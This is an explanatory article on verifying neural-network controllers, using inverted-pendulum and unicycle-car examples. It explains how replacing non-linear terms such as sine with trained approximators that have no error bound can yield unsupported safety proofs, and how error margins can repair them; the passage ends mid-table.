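# Neural-network approximations of non-linear environment models in verification, and how they can produce false safety proofs

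## How a verifier proves that a neural controller is safe, and why non-linear terms are replaced

A neural-network control system is a machine, or a simulation of one, in which a trained neural network chooses the control actions. Researchers have built such controllers to balance pendulums and to keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Testing a system from many starting points can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because a starting point that leads to failure may lie between those tested. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no permitted starting point leads to a failure.

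A controller's effect on a pendulum depends on how the pendulum moves, so the verifier (the program that searches for a safety proof) needs a model of the environment as well as the network. This model, which control engineers call the plant, is a set of equations that describe how the system's state changes, given its current state and the control input. Many verifiers accept only piecewise-linear equations, which are made of flat pieces joined together, but the motion of almost anything that swings or turns involves non-linear terms such as sin(x). Some researchers have therefore trained a small neural network to approximate the non-linear term and put it in the term's place. The verifier then proves safety for the altered equations, and that proof may not hold for the original ones.

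### The closed loop and the reachable set

An inverted pendulum is enough to show how such proofs work. A ball sits at the end of a weightless rod, a motor at the pivot applies a torque, and the task is to bring the ball upright and hold it there. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, set this pendulum as a problem in a friendly competition between verification tools. With their values for mass, length and gravity, and no friction, the equation of motion is

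θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8u

where θ is the angle from the upright position in radians, θ̈ is the angular acceleration and u is the torque. The sine term is gravity, which pulls the ball further from upright the more it leans. If time runs in steps of 0.05 and ω stands for the angular velocity, the equation becomes a rule for getting from one state (θ, ω) to the next:

θ′ = θ + 0.05ω and ω′ = ω + 0.1 sin θ + 0.4u

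The neural controller takes θ and ω as inputs and outputs u. The environment model takes θ, ω and u and returns the new state, which goes back into the controller. Together they form a closed loop. The loop as a whole has to be safe, because a controller that looks sensible in isolation can still drive the pendulum into an unsafe state over twenty steps.

In the competition, the pendulum may start at any angle between 1.0 and 1.2 radians (57 to 69 degrees from upright) and with any angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. These ranges form a rectangle of infinitely many starting states, so simulation can't cover them all. Verifiers instead work with the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time from any allowed start. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, defines it step by step. The reachable set at time 0 is the starting set, and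 the reachable set at time t + 1 contains every state that one pass through the loop can produce from the reachable set at time t.

An avoid property holds if no trajectory enters a given unsafe set within a given time. The competition's requirement that the pendulum's angle lie between 0 and 1 at every step from 10 to 20 is an avoid property, because any angle outside that range counts as unsafe at those steps. A reach property holds if every trajectory enters a given target set within a given time, for example if the pendulum always comes within 0.1 radians of upright at some point in the first 20 steps.

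Once a tool has the reachable sets, it checks both properties by comparing sets geometrically. The avoid property holds if no reachable set overlaps the unsafe set for its time step. The reach property holds if at least one reachable set lies wholly inside the target, but this condition is sufficient, not necessary. Under the definition in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), trajectories from different starting states may reach the target at different times, so a controller can satisfy the reach property even if the trajectories are never all inside the target at once.

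Both definitions include a time limit because, without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a loop ever reaches a given set. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. The result holds even when the plant simply adopts the controller's output as its new state, because a network repeatedly fed its own output can simulate a general-purpose computer. Verifiers therefore mostly check only a fixed number of steps.

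### From a network to linear constraints

One established way to get a proof is to translate the whole loop into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A MILP is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can take any real value and others only whole-number values. Commercial solvers can find values that satisfy the whole list or show that none exist. Gurobi is the best known of these solvers in this literature.

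Networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, fit this format exactly. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: y = max(0, x). Everything else in such a network is multiplication by fixed weights and addition, which is linear already. The ReLU has one kink, and one binary variable is enough to describe it. Suppose that x is known to lie between a lower bound l, which is negative, and an upper bound u, which is positive. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives the encoding:

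y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≤ u·a, a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 0, the last inequality gives y ≤ 0, and with y ≥ 0 this forces y = 0. If a = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ x, and with y ≥ x this forces y = x. The constraints also prevent the solver from picking the wrong case. For example, if l = −2, u = 3 and x = 2, setting a = 0 would require both y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 2, which is impossible, so a must be 1 and y must be 2. The constraints therefore admit exactly the input-output pairs of the ReLU.

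Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, extended this approach from single networks to closed loops. Their ReLU encoding differs slightly, using one large constant in place of the two bounds. They write constraints for the controller and the environment model, then copy both sets once for every time step, with fresh variable names, and tie the output of each copy to the input of the next. This is called unrolling. A solution to the unrolled program is a complete trajectory, with a starting state, a torque at every step and every state that follows.

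To prove a property, the verifier adds the property's negation to the constraints and checks whether the solver can find a solution. For the pendulum at step 10, it adds θ₁₀ ≥ 1 in one check and θ₁₀ ≤ 0 in another, then repeats both checks for each step up to step 20. Any solution is a counterexample, a trajectory that leaves the band or touches its edge. If the solver establishes that none of the checks has a solution, then no starting state in the rectangle leads out of the band, and the property is proved. For a reach property, the negation has to hold at every step at once, so the solver looks for a trajectory that stays outside the target all the way to the deadline.

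The drawback of this encoding is its size. In Akintunde and colleagues' pendulum experiments, each time step added about 1,214 constraints and 973 variables, 246 of them binary. The solver took 0.06 seconds for one step and between 77 and 150 seconds for eight, depending on the angle in the query. They proved that the problem for a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in solving time in the worst case.

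### Why a sine does not fit, and what to do about it

Linear constraints have flat boundaries, and a finite number of binary variables lets a program switch between only finitely many flat pieces. These pieces cannot exactly reproduce sin θ over an interval, because its graph curves everywhere except at isolated points. They cannot exactly reproduce a product of two variables either. Multiplying a state variable by a fixed number is linear, but if both factors can change, the graph is a curved surface. For example, along the line x = y, the product xy equals x², which is a parabola. Such products appear in models of vehicles that steer, since a vehicle's sideways speed is its speed times the sine of its heading.

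The only non-linear term in the pendulum model is sin θ, in the equation ω′ = ω + 0.1 sin θ + 0.4u. Once sin θ is replaced, this equation can go into the program, as θ′ = θ + 0.05ω already can. The literature describes three possible replacements.

Akintunde and colleagues chose to approximate the non-linear term with a small ReLU network trained on samples of it. They trained networks for sin θ and cos θ and combined the outputs linearly to rebuild the pendulum's equations. The solver already accepts ReLU networks, so the code that encodes the controller also encodes the environment. Training needs only input-output samples, so the method also works where the environment is a simulator and nobody has written out its equations. It applies equally to a sine, a product or a more complicated term.

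The method lacks an error bound, a proved upper limit on the gap between the term and its replacement over a stated region. Akintunde and colleagues define an approximator as having error at most ε, but they leave the measure of error open, and their example is the average difference over a representative sample. A small average can hide much larger errors at individual points. For example, if a network is exactly right at 990 sample points and off by 0.05 at the other ten, its average error is 0.0005. The average also gives no information about the error between sample points. Akintunde and colleagues also appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some network approximates any given continuous function as closely as desired, but does not bound the error of the network that a particular training run produces.

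Guaranteed upper and lower bounds are the main alternative within the MILP format. The encoding replaces the sine with a new variable v and two piecewise-linear functions, one proved to lie below the sine and one above it, and v can take any value between them. These bounds are tight over the pendulum's starting range. Between 1.0 and 1.2 the sine curves downwards, so the straight line joining its endpoints lies below it and the tangent at 1.1 lies above it, and the two lines are never more than 0.005 apart. The OVERT method (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) builds such bounds automatically.

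A verifier can also avoid MILP by using a solver that handles the sine directly. For a long time this was slow. Sidrane and colleagues tried dReal, a general solver for non-linear problems over the real numbers, on a pendulum over 25 steps. It reached their 12-hour limit without an answer, while their own bounds-plus-MILP method took 77 seconds. Newer tools do much better. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that treats sines, products and neural networks alike as elementary operations. It computes a linear lower and upper bound for each operation over a box of inputs. For example, if x ≥ l and y ≥ m, then (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ mx + ly − lm, which gives a linear lower bound on the product. Where the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the box in two and tries again, processing tens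 of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor.

General optimisation software has moved the same way. Global solvers enclose each difficult non-linear term between convex estimators and then search the space piece by piece (Montez, 2025). Gurobi, the solver used in most of the MILP work, now handles non-linear constraints this way, according to the *Nonlinear Constraints* page of its manual. It also offers a fixed piecewise-linear approximation for simple functions of one variable, but a user who selects that option is again verifying a replaced model. The exclusion of sin(x) is therefore a limit of the MILP format, not of verification in general. In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues reported that their new solver, which combines guaranteed bounds with this kind of piece-by-piece search, handled 10 of 12 competition problems. The two MILP-based tools in their comparison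 could attempt only four, mainly because the controllers in the others were not pure ReLU networks.

These solvers also use upper and lower bounds on the sine, but they recompute the bounds as the boxes shrink, whereas OVERT writes them into the program before the solver starts. Unlike both, the trained approximator replaces one curve with another and leaves the distance between them unknown.

### What a proof about a replaced model is worth

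An over-approximation is a replacement model that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. The pair of bounds on the sine gives an over-approximation because the true value of sin θ lies between them for every θ. The true next state is therefore among the next states that the replacement allows. This holds at every step, so every trajectory of the original pendulum is also a trajectory of the replacement. If the solver proves that no trajectory of the replacement leaves the safe band, no trajectory of the original does either.

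This argument fails at its first step when the model uses a trained approximator. The network returns a single value for the sine, and when that value is slightly wrong, as it usually is, the model excludes the true next state. Sidrane and colleagues make this point about a group of earlier papers, including Akintunde and colleagues', each of which uses a data-driven model that "neither underapproximates nor overapproximates" the original dynamics. Finding no counterexamples in such a model does not prove that the original system has none.

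A verification method is sound if its "proved" verdicts are always true of the model they are stated for. Akintunde and colleagues prove that their encoding has a solution if and only if the target states are reachable, and there is no reason to doubt this, leaving aside rounding errors in the solver. But the theorem is about the piecewise-linear environment, which for the pendulum is the one containing the trained networks. The method can therefore be sound and its verdicts still mislead readers about the pendulum itself.

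A false proof is a "proved" verdict for a property that fails in the original model. An unsupported proof is a "proved" verdict whose argument does not carry over to the original model, whether or not the property holds there. Every false proof is unsupported, but many unsupported proofs will have true conclusions, particularly where the approximation is good and the system stays far from the unsafe set. The verdict looks the same in both cases. Showing that a proof is false requires finding a trajectory of the original model that breaks the property, while reading how the approximate model was built is enough to show that a proof is unsupported.

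A counterexample is much easier to check than a safety proof, because it is a single trajectory that anyone can replay. The check runs the controller on the original equations from the starting state that the solver found. If the failure still occurs, the property is false of the original, however crude the replacement was. If it does not, the counterexample was spurious, meaning that the replacement caused it, and whether the property holds remains unknown. Over-approximations also produce spurious counterexamples, since they allow behaviour that the original lacks. For the same reason, as Akinwande and colleagues note, failing to prove safety with over-approximated reachable sets does not show that the system is unsafe.

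One of Akintunde and colleagues' results is detailed enough to check by hand. Their pendulum has different constants from the competition's. The velocity rule is ω′ = ω + 0.75 sin θ + 0.15u, and the angle then changes by 0.05ω′. They asked whether the angle could still be at least π/100, about 0.031, after two steps, and the solver returned a trajectory where it is. The trajectory starts at angle 0.049 and velocity 0.115. A torque of −1.54 takes it to (0.045, −0.075), and a torque of −0.93 then takes it to (0.037, −0.176). With the true sine, the same start and first torque give a velocity of −0.079 instead of −0.075. Rounding in the printed figures is too small to explain the difference, and the sine network is the likely cause. The second torque then gives an angle of 0.036, which is still above 0.031, so the counterexample still holds. The controller would receive a slightly different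 velocity at the second step and might output a slightly different torque, but the torque would have to change from −0.93 to about −1.5 to bring the angle below 0.031.

The proofs in the same paper cannot be checked in a comparable way, because they give no trajectory to replay. In one experiment the pendulum starts between π/16 and π/8 to the right of upright with a velocity between 0.10 and 0.18, and the solver searches for a case where a single step leaves it with a velocity of 0.20 or more. It found none, and Akintunde and colleagues concluded that the controller behaves as desired on that side. That may be true, but if the sine network's output is too low by 0.005 somewhere in that range, the true velocity there is almost 0.004 higher than the modelled one. We cannot tell from the answer "no solution" whether the highest modelled velocity was 0.15 or 0.199, and in the second case an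 error of that size could take the true velocity past 0.20. The proof therefore does not establish the claim for all starting states of the original pendulum.

Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They list the approximated environment as a limitation whose effect grows with the number of steps, and say that longer runs need finer approximations. A finer approximation makes a false proof less likely, but the proof remains unsupported until someone bounds the error and includes that bound in the model. Later work on neural abstractions does this for trained networks.

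### Time steps as a second replacement

The pendulum model in this section is already an approximation, even before a network approximates the sine. The equation of motion describes continuous movement, but the rule for θ′ and ω′ advances in time steps of 0.05. This rule comes from Euler discretisation, which replaces a differential equation with fixed time steps and holds the rate of change constant during each step.

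This also introduces an error. If the pendulum starts at an angle of 1.0 with no velocity and no torque, the Euler rule leaves the angle at exactly 1.0 after the first step, because the velocity was zero when the step began. Under the differential equation, gravity acts throughout the step and the angle grows to about 1.002. The difference is small, but the competition's safe band ends at exactly 1.0 and the run is twenty steps long. A proof about the stepped model also covers only the moments at which the steps end, so in principle a pendulum could leave the band and return between two of them. Johnson and colleagues therefore state the pendulum's safety requirement twice, once for discrete and once for continuous time.

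Whether this matters depends on how the environment was originally defined. Akintunde and colleagues took their pendulum from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks, where it was already defined by a stepwise rule, so the sine network is their only replacement. The competition's pendulum was originally defined by a differential equation. A proof about it that uses both Euler steps and a sine network relies on two replacements, and repairing one does not repair the other. OVERT's guarantee, for example, extends a proof to the stepped pendulum with the true sine, but not to the differential equation. Sidrane and colleagues call a continuous system and its discretised version fundamentally different, and they declined to compare their tool with tools made for continuous time.

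## The inverted pendulum: how an error in the sine term moves the reachable set

A proof about a pendulum with an approximated sine also holds for the true sine if someone bounds the approximation error and works out how far it can move the pendulum during the run. This short calculation shows why the same sine error can be harmless with one controller but invalidate the proof with another. Many of the published proofs that need this calculation come from Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London, which built the verifier VenMAS.

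### Which environments the Imperial College group approximated

The group calls the controller an agent and describes the environment by a transition function, which takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the next state or states. In Akintunde and colleagues (2018), this function returns a single next state. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) allows several, up to a fixed number, so that the model can include things the agent cannot predict, such as how sharply a pilot responds to a warning. The possible futures then form a tree, and a safety proof has to cover every branch. The journal version, published under the same title (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), describes VenMAS in full.

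The methods in all three papers require a piecewise-linear transition function before verification starts. Two of the group's test problems meet this requirement without a trained approximator. In the frozen lake problem, an agent crosses a three-by-three grid of icy tiles, two of which are holes, and may slip to either side of the direction it chose. The problem has nine positions and four directions, so linear constraints can reproduce its rules exactly.

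The other problem is aircraft collision avoidance. Once a second, a set of nine networks advises a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. If h is the height of the other aircraft relative to the pilot's own, v the pilot's climb rate and a the acceleration, the state one second later is h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a. These equations are already linear, so anyone can replay a counterexample without a discrepancy. In one counterexample from the competition report by Johnson and colleagues, the other aircraft starts 129 feet below and the pilot is descending at 22.5 feet per second. With an acceleration of 8.05 feet per second squared, the equations give heights of −110.525, −100.1 and −97.725 feet, exactly as printed, and the last is inside the 100-foot danger zone.

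Even here, Akintunde and colleagues simplified the environment in a way that affects proofs. In the original aircraft model, a pilot told not to descend may choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. They allow only g/4, 7g/24 and g/3, because their definition limits the number of next states. A proof that the aircraft stay apart therefore covers only pilots who pick one of these three values each second. It doesn't cover a pilot who picks a value in between, whose slightly different height might lead the networks to give different advice. The competition organisers wrote the three values into their version of the problem, so the proof matches that version.

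The pendulum experiments used trained networks. Akintunde and colleagues considered training one network to imitate the whole environment, but found it easier to train separate networks for the non-linear parts. Their account of the experiments does not include the networks' sizes, the number of training samples or the error. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) reused the method for a controller with memory and again reported no error. For the 2020 competition, the group trained a new sine network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 nodes. Johnson and colleagues report its size but not its training data or accuracy.

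| Problem | Year | Environment model | Approximation error reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2018 | trained networks for sine and cosine | none |
| Pendulum, controller with memory | 2019 | trained network | none |
| Aircraft | 2020, 2021 | linear equations, three accelerations per advisory | no trained approximator |
| Frozen lake | 2021 | exact constraints | no approximation |
| Competition pendulum | 2020 | trained sine network, 16 and 8 nodes | none |

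### Estimating the missing error from printed trajectories

The 2018 paper contains enough figures for a rough estimate. Its velocity rule is ω′ = ω + 0.75 sin θ + 0.15u, and Akintunde and colleagues print three steps with the state before, the torque and the state after. Solving the rule for the sine gives the value that the environment model must have used:

| Angle θ | True sin θ | Value implied by the printed step | Difference |
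|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.055 | +0.006 |
| 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.051 | +0.006 |
| −0.049 | −0.049 | −0.043 | +0.006 |

Rounding in the printed figures could account for at most about half of each difference, so the sine network's output is probably slightly too high near the upright position. An error of 0.006 is a realistic size, but it is not a bound, because three steps at two or three nearby angles don't show the error elsewhere.

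The third row comes from an experiment on the left-hand side of the pendulum. It tested whether a single step could take a pendulum already falling left to a velocity of −0.20 or below. The solver found a case that ends at exactly −0.200. With the true sine the velocity is −0.204, so the counterexample holds. The printed starting angle of −0.049 is outside the range given in the text, −π/8 to −π/16 (about −0.39 to −0.20), so one of the two is presumably a misprint.

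### What "sound and complete" covers

In the competition report, Johnson and colleagues call VenMAS "sound and complete (modulo numerical issues)". Completeness is the converse of soundness: a complete method proves every property that holds, given enough time, and returns no spurious counterexamples. Akintunde and colleagues prove both in a single 2021 theorem, which states that their procedure answers "false" exactly when the system violates the property.

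Like the group's 2018 theorems, this one applies to the piecewise-linear model. In the frozen lake, that model is the problem itself, so the theorem guarantees an answer to the user's question. It gives no such guarantee for the competition pendulum, because the model there moves in Euler steps under a gravity term computed by a 24-node network.

Akintunde and colleagues present completeness as the advantage of their approach over tools that over-approximate reachable sets, and list "the lack of false positives and false negatives" among its benefits. With a trained approximator, however, VenMAS gives exact answers about an altered pendulum. OVERT can return spurious counterexamples, but its proofs hold for the stepped pendulum with the true sine. A user who wants a proof has more reason to want OVERT's guarantee than VenMAS's exactness.

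The phrase "modulo numerical issues" refers to rounding in the solver. By default, Gurobi tolerates constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶. The sine error suggested by the 2018 trajectories is about 6,000 times larger. Johnson and colleagues mention the neural approximators a few sentences later but don't restrict the soundness claim to account for them.

### How an error in one step grows over many

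Let F be the true rule for one step and G the same rule with the approximated sine. Starting from the same state, F gives xₖ after k steps and G gives yₖ. Let ε be the largest possible difference between F and G after one step from the same state, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of F can multiply the distance between two states. If L = 1.1, two states 0.01 apart are at most 0.011 apart after one step of F.

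The gap after the next step has two sources. The true rule stretches the existing gap, and the approximated rule adds a new error:

|F(xₖ) − G(yₖ)| ≤ |F(xₖ) − F(yₖ)| + |F(yₖ) − G(yₖ)| ≤ L·|xₖ − yₖ| + ε

Since the runs start together, the gap is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. Summing this series gives the general bound:

gap after k steps ≤ ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

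The bound is kε if L is 1, and it grows exponentially with k if L is larger. Every true trajectory stays within this distance of the modelled trajectory that starts from the same state, so the true reachable set at step k lies inside the modelled reachable set enlarged by that distance on all sides.

The bound on ε has to hold at every state the modelled pendulum can visit. An average error over training samples is not enough, for the reasons given earlier. A bound over the training range is also not enough if the pendulum leaves that range, because a ReLU network continues in a straight line outside its data while the sine keeps curving.

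In the competition pendulum, θ′ = θ + 0.05ω and ω′ = ω + 0.1 sin θ + 0.4u. Suppose for now that both versions receive the same sequence of torques, and take the distance between two states to be the larger of the angle gap and the velocity gap. If the sine network is wrong by at most δ, one step is wrong by at most ε = 0.1δ, because the velocity update multiplies the sine by 0.1.

We can find L by comparing two states whose angles and velocities differ by at most d. After one step, the angles differ by at most d + 0.05d, or 1.05d. The sine never changes faster than its argument, so the velocities differ by at most d + 0.1d, or 1.1d. The larger factor gives L = 1.1. Since L − 1 is also 0.1, the formula reduces to δ(1.1ᵏ − 1). The gap is at most 1.6δ after 10 steps and 5.7δ after 20. With a sine error of 0.006, the bound at step 20 is 0.034 radians, or about two degrees.

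This bound is loose because it treats the angle and velocity errors as if both always equaled the larger of the two. Tracking them separately takes little extra work. If a is the angle error and b the velocity error, then each step gives a′ ≤ a + 0.05b and b′ ≤ b + 0.1a + 0.1δ. Starting from zero, the angle error after 20 steps is at most 1.08δ and the velocity error at most 2.6δ. The safety requirement concerns only the angle, so for a fixed torque sequence the relevant error bound at step 20 is about one-fifth of the one from the simple formula.

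The 2018 pendulum is more sensitive because its velocity rule multiplies the sine by 0.75 instead of 0.1. The same calculation gives an angle error of up to 1.7δ after eight steps, or 0.010 if δ is 0.006. Akintunde and colleagues asked whether the angle could still exceed various thresholds after up to eight steps, and the smallest threshold, π/500 or 0.0063, is smaller than that error. Near upright, the approximated sine is too high, which pushes the modelled pendulum further to the right than the true one. With fixed torques, a proof that the modelled angle stays below the threshold would therefore carry over to the true pendulum. But the sign of the offset is a matter of luck, and the argument depends on it staying the same at every angle the pendulum visits.

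### Adding the controller's reaction

In a closed loop, the torque depends on the state. A small error in the modelled angle gives the controller a slightly wrong input, so it outputs a slightly different torque, which also changes the next state. Let K be the maximum change in torque per unit change in the state. The rule multiplies the torque by 0.4, so two states at distance d can now lead to velocities that differ by up to 1.1d + 0.4Kd. The stretching factor rises to L = 1.1 + 0.4K.

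| Controller sensitivity K | L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (torques fixed) | 1.1 | 1.6δ | 5.7δ |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.6δ | 19δ |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.3δ | 63δ |
| 1 | 1.5 | 11δ | 665δ |
| 2 | 1.9 | 68δ | 42,000δ |

A sensitivity of 1, where an extra tenth of a radian changes the torque by a tenth of a unit, is modest for a controller that has to catch a falling pendulum. Even at this sensitivity, a sine error of 0.006 gives a bound of 4 radians at step 20, which is useless because it is more than half a full turn.

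These figures are the formula's worst case, and the gap is usually much smaller with a real controller. The formula assumes that every reaction of the controller widens the gap, but a controller that balances a pendulum usually narrows it, because it counteracts deviations whatever their cause.

The simple controller u = −θ − ω, which is not the one from the competition, has a sensitivity of 2, so the table gives a bound of 42,000δ. But substituting it into the velocity rule gives ω′ = 0.6ω + 0.1 sin θ − 0.4θ. The controller reduces the weight on the old velocity from 1 to 0.6, and its response to the angle works against gravity. As long as the pendulum stays above the horizontal, no step can widen a velocity gap, and the angle rule alone sets L = 1.05. The bound after 20 steps falls to 3.3δ, lower than if the controller did not react. A constant sine error would only make this pendulum settle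 about δ/3 away from upright.

The bound for the same controller is 42,000δ if the analysis ignores the direction in which the controller pushes, and 3.3δ if it takes that direction into account. The looser bound is easy to get for a trained network, because multiplying the norms of its weight matrices gives a valid K, though usually one that is far too large. The tighter bound requires analyzing the controller and the environment together over the region where the pendulum moves. That is close to the verification problem itself, which is a good reason to include the error bound in the model at each step and have the solver compute its effects.

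For some controllers, no value of K exists. The 2019 controller, for example, computes two scores and applies a torque of −1 or +1, depending on which is higher. When the scores are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small error in the state can flip the torque, which changes that pendulum's next velocity by 0.3. The aircraft networks also choose the highest-scoring of several options, but with exact equations there is no error to change their choice.

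One of the 2019 results shows how a flipped torque could change the outcome. Akintunde and colleagues asked whether the pendulum always stays within π/70, or 0.045, to the left of upright after three steps. The solver returned a trajectory that starts upright and at rest, receives a torque of −1 three times and ends at an angle of −0.046 with a velocity of −0.472. With the true sine, the same torques give −0.046 and −0.473, so the environment model was accurate here and the failure still occurs. But the angle exceeds the limit by only 0.0015. If the small difference in state had flipped the last torque to +1, the pendulum would have ended at −0.031, well within the limit. The counterexample therefore holds unless the controller's two scores are almost equal at one of those states, which could be checked by replaying the trajectory with the actual network.

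### Checking against a smaller target

Given a bound Eₖ on the gap between the true and modelled trajectories at each step k, the proof is simple to repair. For an avoid property, the verifier enlarges the unsafe set by Eₖ in every direction and checks that no modelled trajectory enters the enlarged set at step k. Each true trajectory is within Eₖ of a modelled one, so it cannot be in the original unsafe set at that step. For a reach property, the verifier shrinks the target by Eₖ. If a modelled trajectory lands in the smaller target at step k, the true trajectory from the same start lands in the original target.

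In the competition, the pendulum's angle must lie between 0 and 1 from step 10 to step 20. The repaired check requires the modelled angle to lie between Eₖ and 1 − Eₖ. With the torques fixed and a sine error of 0.006, the simple formula narrows the band at step 20 to between 0.034 and 0.966, while tracking the angle's error separately narrows it only to between 0.0065 and 0.9935. A controller that brings the pendulum well inside the band would pass either check. If the requirement were to come within 0.1 of upright, the simple formula would tighten that to 0.066.

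With K = 1 and the crude value of L, the band disappears unless the sine error is below 0.00075. To lose no more than 0.01 at each end, the error would have to be below 0.000015. Straight segments joined at points on the sine curve could guarantee that accuracy between 0 and 1.2 radians, but they would need about 110 pieces, compared with six for an error of 0.006. The extra pieces add binary variables at every time step, and those variables are what make the MILP slow.

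The repair can prove that the true pendulum is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the modelled pendulum enters the enlarged unsafe set, the true pendulum may still be safe, so the result is "unknown". The method then has to improve the approximation, compute a tighter bound or replay the suspicious trajectory with the true sine. The repair therefore loses the completeness that VenMAS has for its own model.

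In its published pendulum experiments, the group checked the original thresholds against the approximated environment, without this adjustment. Adding a margin would not have required changing the solver, since the enlarged set is still defined by linear constraints, but it would have required a proved δ for the sine network and a usable L for the closed loop.

### Approximation "to arbitrary precision" and unlimited time

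The group's later papers keep the assumption about environments and extend the range of properties that can be verified. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, assume that the transition rule is piecewise linear or can be approximated to any precision by a piecewise-linear rule. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, make the same assumption for systems with several agents and call it "insignificant".

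For a fixed number of steps, the growth formula partly supports this assumption. If the true system satisfies an avoid property with some margin and L is finite, a small enough ε keeps the accumulated error within that margin, so a sufficiently accurate approximation would allow a valid proof. The assumption doesn't specify how small ε must be, or whether the approximation in a given experiment is that accurate. For the pendulum, the required ε ranges over several orders of magnitude depending on the controller. The assumption also doesn't help where the property holds with no margin, or where the controller switches abruptly between actions.

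Both later papers also verify properties without a time limit, such as "the pendulum never leaves this region". For these properties, the growth formula gives no useful bound if L is 1 or more, because the accumulated error grows without limit however small ε is. If L is below 1, the gap never exceeds ε/(1 − L), so one margin is enough for all time.

Adding an error margin to the algorithm that Hosseini and Lomuscio propose is a better way to handle such properties. Their algorithm takes the region C in which the system should remain, computes every action the agent could take there, and checks that one step from anywhere in C leads back into C. If so, the system can never leave. The argument also holds for the true environment if every modelled step from C ends in C shrunk by ε. The true step is at most ε away from the modelled one, so it also ends in C, and the next step starts in C again.

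The error therefore never accumulates, and L doesn't matter. If a suitable region exists, a proof for unlimited time can need a smaller margin than a proof for 20 steps. Such a region can be hard to find, and the 2023 method can fail to prove a true property. Hosseini and Lomuscio don't include the margin ε in their check, so when the environment is approximated, their proof applies only to the approximation.

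### The 2020 competition result

In the 2020 competition, VenMAS and OVERT both analysed the pendulum in Euler steps of 0.05. Johnson and colleagues report the following results:

| Tool | Treatment of the sine | Step 10 | Later steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VenMAS | trained network, no error bound | violation | safe from 11 to 20 | 0.27 seconds for the violation, 383 seconds for the proof |
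| OVERT | guaranteed upper and lower bounds | violation | safe from 11 to 40 | 70 seconds for the violation, 250 seconds for all steps to 40 |

The requirement as written is therefore false. From some starting states, the controller needs one more step than allowed to bring the angle below 1. A third tool, NNV, also reported the pendulum as unsafe after 65.5 seconds, but NNV over-approximates the reachable set, so its result alone would not prove a violation. The OVERT team proved the violation by turning their counterexample at step 10 into a true trajectory of the stepped pendulum.

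The result for steps 11 to 20 matters more here, because it is a proof. VenMAS's verdict was unsupported, but OVERT proved the same statement by a method that does apply to the stepped pendulum, apart from rounding, which shows that the verdict was true. Without OVERT's proof, we would not know whether VenMAS had produced a false proof.

The agreement also limits how far the sine network can have moved the reachable set. In both models, the largest possible angle is above 1 at step 10 but not at step 11. In OVERT's plots the pendulum's speed does not go much beyond 0.6, so the angle changes by about 0.03 at most in one step. If speeds in the VenMAS model were similar, the largest angle at step 10 was between 1 and roughly 1.03 in both models, so the two values differed by at most about 0.03.

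This agreement is good evidence that the verdict was right, but it is a weak test of the sine network's accuracy. With the torques fixed, tracking the angle and velocity errors separately gives an angle error of only 0.23δ at step 10. Even a very poor network, whose sine was wrong by 0.1 at every step, would shift the angle by no more than 0.023 and could still have produced the same verdicts. The sine term has little effect on the outcome because gravity is weak in this benchmark and ten steps cover only half a unit of time.

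VenMAS and OVERT also both replaced the differential equation with Euler steps, so their agreement could not reveal an error in that replacement, and it leaves open what the pendulum does under the original equation. The rules add some confusion because the discrete requirement covers steps 10 to 20, which correspond to times 0.5 to 1.0, but the continuous requirement covers times 10 to 20. Read literally, these are different stretches of the pendulum's motion, so one tool could correctly prove the discrete requirement while another correctly refuted the continuous one, or the reverse.

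## The unicycle car: a proof of reaching the target that rests on approximated products

The 2020 competition also included a car that has to drive to a small target and nearly stop there. VenMAS was the only tool that year to return a verdict on the car, so no second proof supported its result, whereas OVERT's proof had supported the pendulum result. The car's equations contain two products of changing quantities, and the VenMAS team replaced both with trained networks.

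### The car and its target

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, used the car as a test problem for their own verification method. They modelled it as a unicycle, which has a position, a heading and a speed and can turn on the spot. The position is (x₁, x₂), the heading x₃ is an angle in radians measured from the x₁ axis, and the speed x₄ is negative when the car reverses. The equations give the rate of change of each variable:

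ẋ₁ = x₄ cos x₃, ẋ₂ = x₄ sin x₃, ẋ₃ = u₂, ẋ₄ = u₁ + w

The term w is a disturbance between −0.0001 and 0.0001. The controller sets the acceleration u₁ and the turning rate u₂. It is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 500 nodes, which Dutta and colleagues trained to imitate a conventional controller. It reads the state every 0.2 seconds and holds its outputs constant until the next reading.

In the competition version, the car must get from the starting box to the target box within 10 seconds:

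| Variable | Starting box | Target box |
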